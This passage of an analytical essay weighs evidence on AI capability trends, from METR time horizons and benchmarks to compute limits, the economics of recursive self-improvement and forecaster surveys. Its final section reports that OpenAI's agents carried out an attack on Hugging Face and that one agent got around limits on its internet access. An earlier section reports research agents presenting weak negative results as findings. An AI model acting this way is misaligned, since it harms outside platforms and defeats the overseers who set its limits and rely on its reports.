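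Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Some of the growth after GPT-4 was within this easier range. But growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above that range and at least as fast. The horizon went from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, in a little over a year.

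Nobody has a theory showing that the exponential trend must continue. METR found that an exponential fitted the results for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR's data show no sign of a ceiling yet, but they can't show where one might be, because an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off, looks just like an exponential in its early stages.

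METR has since extended the chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

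### A second measure of progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score. It covers more than software and doesn't depend on timing people. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own", 2026).

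The two rates cover different periods and versions of the index, so the difference between them is weak evidence of acceleration. Both count against the view that progress has stalled. But the index has no natural unit, so we can't infer from a gain of 14 points how many more jobs a model can do. A small increase in the score could mean a large increase in usefulness, or the reverse.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus counters the excitement over Mythos Preview by pointing out that the model was close to the existing trend on Epoch's broader index. Its remarkable time horizon may therefore show that Anthropic had become especially good at software. METR's later review of Anthropic did find its models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

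### Reliability

Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard. He argues that generative AI's biggest problem has been reliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address.

A model's horizon can be much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's older tasks, the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models. The horizon would have to double another 3.4 times to close a gap of that size. On the same assumptions as before, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks between early 2028 and the spring of 2030.

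METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Repeated attempts don't solve the problem, because a model may fail at the same task every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third, and only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. It would help more if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, since four attempts would then produce at least one success 94% of the time.

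OpenAI has published figures from its researchers' actual work, which is a better test than any benchmark. *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) complete research tasks without help. The top half of the table shows these estimates. The bottom half applies METR's curve to them, treating every task in a group as having the group's middle length.

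| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the implied 80% horizon hardly moved. This happened because the agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve (*b* fell from about 1.0 to 0.66). The 80% horizons are very rough, since they extend a curve drawn through only two points to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

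The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion about the 80% level. For the models in use at OpenAI and Google, he estimates that METR's chart would suggest horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, than those in the companies' internal data. He also finds the gap widening. At the start of September, his extrapolation for the best models was 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times his estimate of the real horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

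Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index, not from a METR measurement, and the conversion could be off. Critics have also suggested to him that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If an agent can't finish 15% of its tasks for reasons outside its control, such as a missing password, it needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI itself warns that the mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers hand over different work as agents improve, and this could either hide or exaggerate progress.

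Even so, these figures cast serious doubt on using METR's chart to measure how much work AI can do unattended. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work at high reliability would lag the chart by about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. If the gap widened, AI's ability to do that work would be growing at a slower rate. Seven months of data from one company, whose own researchers chose the tasks, are too little to establish that the rate is slower.

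The optimistic view is most plausible for tasks whose results a person can check quickly, because an agent that succeeds half the time can then save a lot of work. It seems much less plausible for tasks that nobody will check.

### Tests and jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued for years that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a profession. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Passing a bar exam shows knowledge of law, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They think that the easier a skill is to test, the less likely it is to resemble the complicated work that takes up most of a professional's time.

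METR's tasks are more like work than an exam is, but METR doesn't claim they are the same as a job. The contractors whose times serve as the human benchmark know nothing about a project before they start. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would often be much quicker. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

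Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems leave almost nothing of substance in the chart. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few penalize mistakes or require care with a limited resource. He also thinks METR's human testers were a small, biased sample of its own peers.

That goes too far. A test on unrealistic tasks can still track a real change, much as a runner's time on a flat track helps predict how she will do on a hill. OpenAI's figures partly support this, since success on real research tasks rose along with the benchmark results. But Witkin's criticism is a strong reason not to convert a horizon into a number of jobs, because that requires the absolute level to be right, not just the direction.

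METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend outside software, in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The data were poorer, but horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, though their levels were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so if AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, it will reach software's current level in 20 months to four years.

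The same unevenness appears within a single company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a model's training but only 25% of requests to write code for running models efficiently. Researchers also found the agents poor at planning experiments and judging research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

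For its November update, METR tried to test judgement directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training methods explain this weakness. Developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a research direction was a good choice, and finding out may take years.

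Judgement has improved, though. On the design task, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, which would make the strongest version of the sceptics' claim hard to test too.

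### Compute, money and power

The trend might also end because companies can't keep paying for it. Throughout the period on METR's chart, they rapidly increased the computing power (compute) behind their models. If the trend depends on that increase, it will slow when compute grows more slowly.

Toby Ord gives reasons to expect slower progress in a series of essays on AI and compute. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models work longer on each problem and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so companies could multiply the amount many times at modest cost. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

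In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be feasible by the end of the decade. Its researchers examined limits from electric power, chip production, the supply of data and delays within large computer systems. They concluded that developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that power and chips were the tightest limits.

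Ord and Epoch could both be right, because Epoch estimates how much compute companies could obtain, while Ord addresses how much the next increase in compute will improve AI. Even if that much compute is available, companies will build at that scale only if investors expect revenue to justify the cost, so capability growth depends partly on adoption.

Suppose that METR's horizon doubles every four months because compute grows exponentially, and that the growth rate of compute then halves. If nothing else changes, the horizon would double every eight months, and going from 16 hours to a working month would take 27 months instead of 14. A moderate slowdown would therefore move the date by about a year, and only a near halt would turn a forecast of 2027 into one of 2045.

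METR looked for such a halt when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It saw no evidence that problems with algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review and said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it covers only one company for one year.

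### What current systems may lack

The sceptics who expect current methods to fall short of AGI disagree about which ability is missing.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel both think that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. When Karpathy told Patel in an interview that AGI was about a decade away, one of his reasons was that models don't retain what people tell them. A new employee may be of little use at first but become indispensable within a year, because she remembers corrections and learns how the organisation works. A model starts each new session without that experience, except for any notes someone gives it. Patel has compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions.

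METR's method can't settle this objection, because its human times come from people who are also new to the project. An AI system could match a series of freelancers and still be worse than a colleague with two years' experience on the project. Very long tasks partly test the objection, though, because METR requires that they can't be split into independent pieces, as a thousand one-hour maths problems could be. A person who spends a month on such a task learns a good deal along the way, so an AI system would need to learn too, or find a substitute such as keeping good notes, to complete it.

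LeCun thinks AI systems lack a model of the world that would let them predict the results of their actions and plan. He believes that learning to predict text doesn't provide one, so large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy quoted him in September 2026. Marcus emphasises reliable generalisation, the ability to apply knowledge to unfamiliar cases. He doubts that Mythos Preview could watch a two-hour film nobody had seen before and discuss its plot sensibly, even though the film would be much shorter than sixteen hours.

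Marcus also thinks much of the recent improvement came from tools around the models, such as programs that run code and check results. If he is right, larger models alone didn't produce the trend, which matters for the argument about scaling. It matters less for forecasting effects on society, because employers are unlikely to mind which part of a system makes it work.

Two benchmark results from 2026 are relevant to these claims. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score at its release in March was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with additional software that used OpenAI-designed methods to manage the information available to the model. On the hardest level of FrontierMath,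 Epoch AI's collection of very difficult maths problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

These results show that current methods can do research-level mathematics and work out the rules of a new environment. LeCun could fairly reply that a simple game is a very small world, but systems that learn a game's rules by playing it have some of the ability he describes. The difference between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 supports Marcus's view that tools are important. It also suggests that tools can partly make up for a model's weakness at keeping track of what it has learned, at least within a game.

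Both benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and neither takes months. The results therefore do almost nothing to answer the objections about learning on the job and judgement. They are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system can solve a very hard problem and still make careless mistakes in ordinary work.

### Erdil and Barnett on what is left to solve

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated all this at length on an Epoch AI podcast while both worked there. They agreed on most of the facts and came to very different forecasts. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, Barnett gave a middle estimate of 10 to 15 years. Erdil's was 30 to 35 years or more. (This comes later than the date of 2045 that Ord reports for Erdil, which was for the automation of remote work.)

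Erdil's case rests on what he calls agency, which includes making plans, noticing when they fail and using common sense. He expects agency and physical skill to be harder to automate than mathematics, an argument that goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Movement and everyday behaviour evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people find them easy and hardly differ in them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people differ in it enormously. A chess grandmaster will easily beat an average club player, for example, but the two walk about equally well. The skills that people find impressive may therefore be easier to automate.

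He supported this with two puzzles by the writer Colin Fraser. In one, a password is in one of 16 files, and whenever a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Language models opened files at random. In the other, a player pays $1 to open each of ten files and wins $3 for finding the password. Finding it takes five or six tries on average, so a sensible player declines, but the models played and lost money. Erdil found it telling that systems which could recall obscure theorems failed at these puzzles.

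Barnett had seen similar failures, such as models getting stuck in loops while trying to use a web browser, but he thought a few years of engineering might fix them. Games, language and mathematics had each looked hard until developers found the right method and applied enough compute. If only one or two such areas remained, large-scale reinforcement learning might solve them too.

Erdil doubted that the list was so short, because solving one problem in AI has usually revealed another that nobody had thought about. He also pointed out that the earlier successes came during a decade when compute grew by about nine orders of magnitude. If compute grows by only three more by 2030, that might be enough to solve one more area, and not necessarily the one that matters most to the economy.

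Erdil had repeatedly shortened his timelines, and Barnett asked why he didn't shorten them all the way. Erdil admitted that progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue had surprised him. But he had not seen comparable progress in agency, and he said there was no trend line for it to extend.

The evidence since then has shifted toward Barnett's view, though not on every point. The FrontierMath result is weaker evidence against Erdil than it seems, because he had already conceded that mathematics was advancing quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to his own examples, since players get no instructions and have to explore and draw simple conclusions from what happens. His claim that agency has no trend line is also weaker now, because OpenAI's agents went from completing 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks to 35% in seven months, and such tasks require some planning and recovery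 from mistakes.

Erdil can fairly answer that these are still software tasks in an AI company, and that the agents' progress at 80% reliability looks slow. Barnett's forecast depends on the agents' results at that reliability starting to rise soon. Erdil's depends either on those results staying low for a long time while nearly every other measure improves, or on physical work holding the economy back. METR's chart, FrontierMath and OpenAI's figures all leave out physical work.

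## Whether AI research by AI will speed up progress

Human researchers produced most of the progress on METR's chart. If AI systems take over their work, later doublings could come much faster than earlier ones. Most forecasts that AI will transform society within a few years assume this acceleration.

A loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for quite different claims. In a research note, METR (2026) found that some writers apply it to any use of AI in AI research, while others reserve it for AI that needs no human help, or for growth faster than an exponential. Even if AI needed no human help, progress might not accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion,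 although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known version of the argument. In the scenario, a leading AI company first builds an automated coder, which does the programming that its staff would otherwise do. Faster programming helps the company build an automated researcher, which also decides what experiments to run and what the results mean. The company runs a great many copies of this researcher, and they soon design systems far better than people at AI research, and then at everything else.

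Getting from one automated researcher to very fast progress depends on copying it. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimates that the number of top human researchers driving the biggest innovations in AI today is only in the "double digits", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with an AI system as good as these researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* share the premise that human-level AI researchers would produce something like Amodei's country of geniuses in under a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

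A person can believe that AI will automate coding and still doubt the advances predicted to follow. A million copies of an AI coder might mostly repeat each other's work, or have to wait for computers to test their ideas on. They might also find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck.

### How the feedback loop works

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for research in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then

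$$g = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire them. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers, so *R* grows with *A*. If *R* and *A* grow in proportion, the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

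Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When software efficiency doubles, so does research effort, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74. The remaining improvements are harder to find, which divides the rate by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.41. Progress is therefore 1.23 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before. If the two exponents were swapped, each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before.

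| Months needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.8, after effort jumps 100-fold | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the top row, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into five years and four months. Economists define an intelligence explosion as this kind of infinite growth in finite time, though real software would reach some limit first.

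The bottom row shows why comparing λ and β isn't enough to predict how fast progress will be over the next few years. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, progress would start out ten times as fast (the square root of 100), even though the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Progress would then slow, returning to its old rate after eleven doublings. Those doublings would take less than four years, compared with eleven years at the old rate. Someone who thinks λ is less than β should therefore still expect a burst of progress if AI suddenly adds a lot of research effort.

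### Steps that stay slow

Making AI research a hundred times faster is much harder than making programming a hundred times faster, because coding is only part of research. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of research time and AI makes it instant. The other 60% takes as long as before, so research runs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. If AI instantly did 90% of the work, research would run ten times as fast, and if it did 99%, a hundred times. Most of the speedup therefore comes from automating the last few percent of the work, which is why the automated researcher matters much more in *AI 2027* than the automated coder.

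Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that as Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But they can switch to projects that need a lot of code and little thought, so 1.67 is probably somewhat too low for an AI company that adapts well.

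Even with many automated researchers, a shortage of chips may keep experiments slow. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. A million automated researchers would have to share those chips. If ideas are useless until they are tested on large models, extra researchers would soon add very little. The chips would matter less if clever researchers could learn as much from small experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used past changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to estimate how far researchers can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes running experiments on the question because experts "disagree wildly" about it.

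AI may also speed up some parts of the software but not others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary stages whose costs add up. If AI makes one stage almost free, the total cost still can't fall below the cost of the other. Some improvements are also limited in size. If the code that runs a model on its chips is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. In either case, AI would speed up progress only temporarily.

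*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples and so far reaches only the low-hanging ones. Two tests fit this comparison well. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Anthropic points out that this code leaves plenty of room for improvement. METR instead gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 and a training program that volunteers had already made many times faster. The agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates, very roughly, that people need 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed on this program,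 so $10,000 of their work would add about four percentage points.

The company Prime Intellect has reported that agents beat a human baseline on the same problem through large-scale automated search, which somewhat weakens the contrast. But frontier developers have already spent years optimising their own software, so their situation resembles METR's test more than Anthropic's.

Finally, the loop might improve AI mainly at the kind of work that improves AI, such as optimising code, where results are easy to check. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes that AI superhuman at everything would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could bring sudden breakthroughs in mathematics and software while most offices change at the usual speed.

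### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code. If coding takes up 40% of research time, doing it eight times as fast would make research only about 1.5 times as fast.

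In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and experienced programmers in an earlier METR trial worked more slowly with AI. People seem to be poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

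The newest measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked at the level of close collaboration or higher on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

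To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If most tasks were already just below level 4, a modest improvement could have raised many of them to that level at once. Even if the 26% took no human time, that alone would make research only 1.35 times as fast.

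Choosing what to do next is a central part of research. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and had models suggest one from the same starting point. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Using only moments when people had chosen badly favored the models. On 127 others, where the human choice was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would have rated the model's suggestion higher around 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the comparison was equally unfair to people both times.

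OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents still couldn't finish most tasks of two to eight hours without help, so the intern needs a lot of supervision. Ramez Naam thinks the company's results on real research tasks have stayed flat. That fits the fact that the length of task the agents can complete with 80% reliability has barely changed, but it fits less well with their rising success rates.

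OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful, though. Willison (2026) describes a chart on which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000. A company might spend that much on experimentation without getting its money's worth, but the rise is at least evidence that doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

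None of these figures directly measures whether AI is improving faster as a result. In September Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled, but its estimate covered only well-defined tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

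### A test on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative outside test. The team gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, web access, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results.

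The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budgets. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and when they criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

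Anthropic had reported a much better result in April. Its agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap they recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, although the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic's agents probably did better than those in the other study mainly because they could see their score go up or down, while the others had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

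Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are also known for expecting slow change, though they released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Companies have since released stronger models, and repeating the work with those would be more useful than further debate about the old ones.

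Favaro and Clark have a good reply to the broader point about judgement. They argue that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from brilliant ideas. If so, agents with mediocre judgement could still contribute a great deal while people choose the direction. This supports a substantial speed-up, but not the scenario in *AI 2027*, where people no longer choose the direction.

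### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They don't assume that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Instead they multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is λ/β. If progress is steady, this equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
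- The gain in research effort when a model improves by one point on Epoch's Capabilities Index.
- The response of the index to better software. Epoch's data imply a figure of 6.5, or about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index adds more than about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI probably gave engineers little or no benefit. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much, each point added about 9%. The product is then a little under 0.6, so AI's contribution speeds up progress but can't by itself keep progress accelerating.

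Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows for the largest models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Replacing the threefold figure with these, with everything else unchanged, moves the threshold to 18% or 7% a point, respectively. At 7%, the loop would already be strong enough. However, the fourfold gain is probably too high, and human labour is only one input to research. A twofold gain would give about 4% a point, which is below every version of the threshold.

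The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, and the effect is probably growing. If staff went from producing twice as much to four times as much during only the last five points, the recent figure would be 14%, almost at the threshold. The evidence seems to favor "not yet", but only weakly. Two of the economists call the calibration in METR's note "very loose", and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

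### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked about this step directly. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, along with 10 superforecasters, estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better software. Growth in effective compute is how much more compute developers would have needed to match a new model using old methods.

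The median expert gave this tripling a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The standard is demanding, since even a doubling of the pace of progress would count as a "no". Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold. If compute kept growing at the same rate, as most participants roughly expected, software would have to improve between five and six times as fast to triple the overall pace of progress.

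Participants also gave forecasts assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. The experts' response is puzzling, since such a result should be strong evidence for acceleration unless they already expected it, but with only eight experts it may just be noise. The median forecaster in each group thought that progress would probably not triple by 2029 even if AI could do a month of research better than people. One reason may be timing. Extrapolations in the 22-author paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggest that AI will automate months-long projects only in mid-2028, which would leave very little time before that deadline.

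The groups' forecasts diverged when the study asked them to assume that a panel of specialists had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Experts then thought a tripling was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful. The groups disagreed even more about the effects on society. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median forecast for each event was above 18% among experts and below 0.5% among superforecasters.

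This gap remained even when both groups were told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most experts thought such an acceleration implied AGI, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided about whether it implied AGI, and thought physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes anyway. Much of the disagreement about society was therefore not about the feedback loop.

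METR warns that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that participants may have understood the questions differently. The forecasts also predate the coding agents of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later survey in which the median expert forecast the score AI would reach on hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A new model soon reached that score. Participants might well give figures higher than 8% and 20% today.

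### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improvement in their original essay. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they say they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI itself. Improving its own design doesn't give a system access to hospital records, the results of a clinical trial or permission to act on them.

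This argument is stronger about deployment than about research. A company can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals or regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere need not stop the loop, though it could reduce the revenue that pays for more compute. Slow adoption would stop the loop only if it held back something the research needs, possibly data from real use. Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. But AI systems can help produce data and practice problems, so this bottleneck may not last long.

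The two sides disagree less about society than their conclusions suggest. Favaro and Clark accept that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. They expect bottlenecks like these to limit how fast most people's lives change, even if AI fully automates its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Evidence about whether it will happen therefore bears on their thesis, even though they don't treat that question as the main point in dispute.

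### Deliberate slowing

AI companies can also slow the loop on purpose, and in 2026 some briefly did. After a July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and said it would resume only with better safeguards. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

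A coordinated slowdown could affect forecasts measured in years, while pauses of a few weeks hardly do. In September, Amodei called for such a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Ifeng (凤凰网) notes that Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its research would probably change if companies coordinated this way.

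According to a joint statement that Clark reproduces, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Favaro and Clark expect Anthropic would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. People outside the industry can also slow development. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

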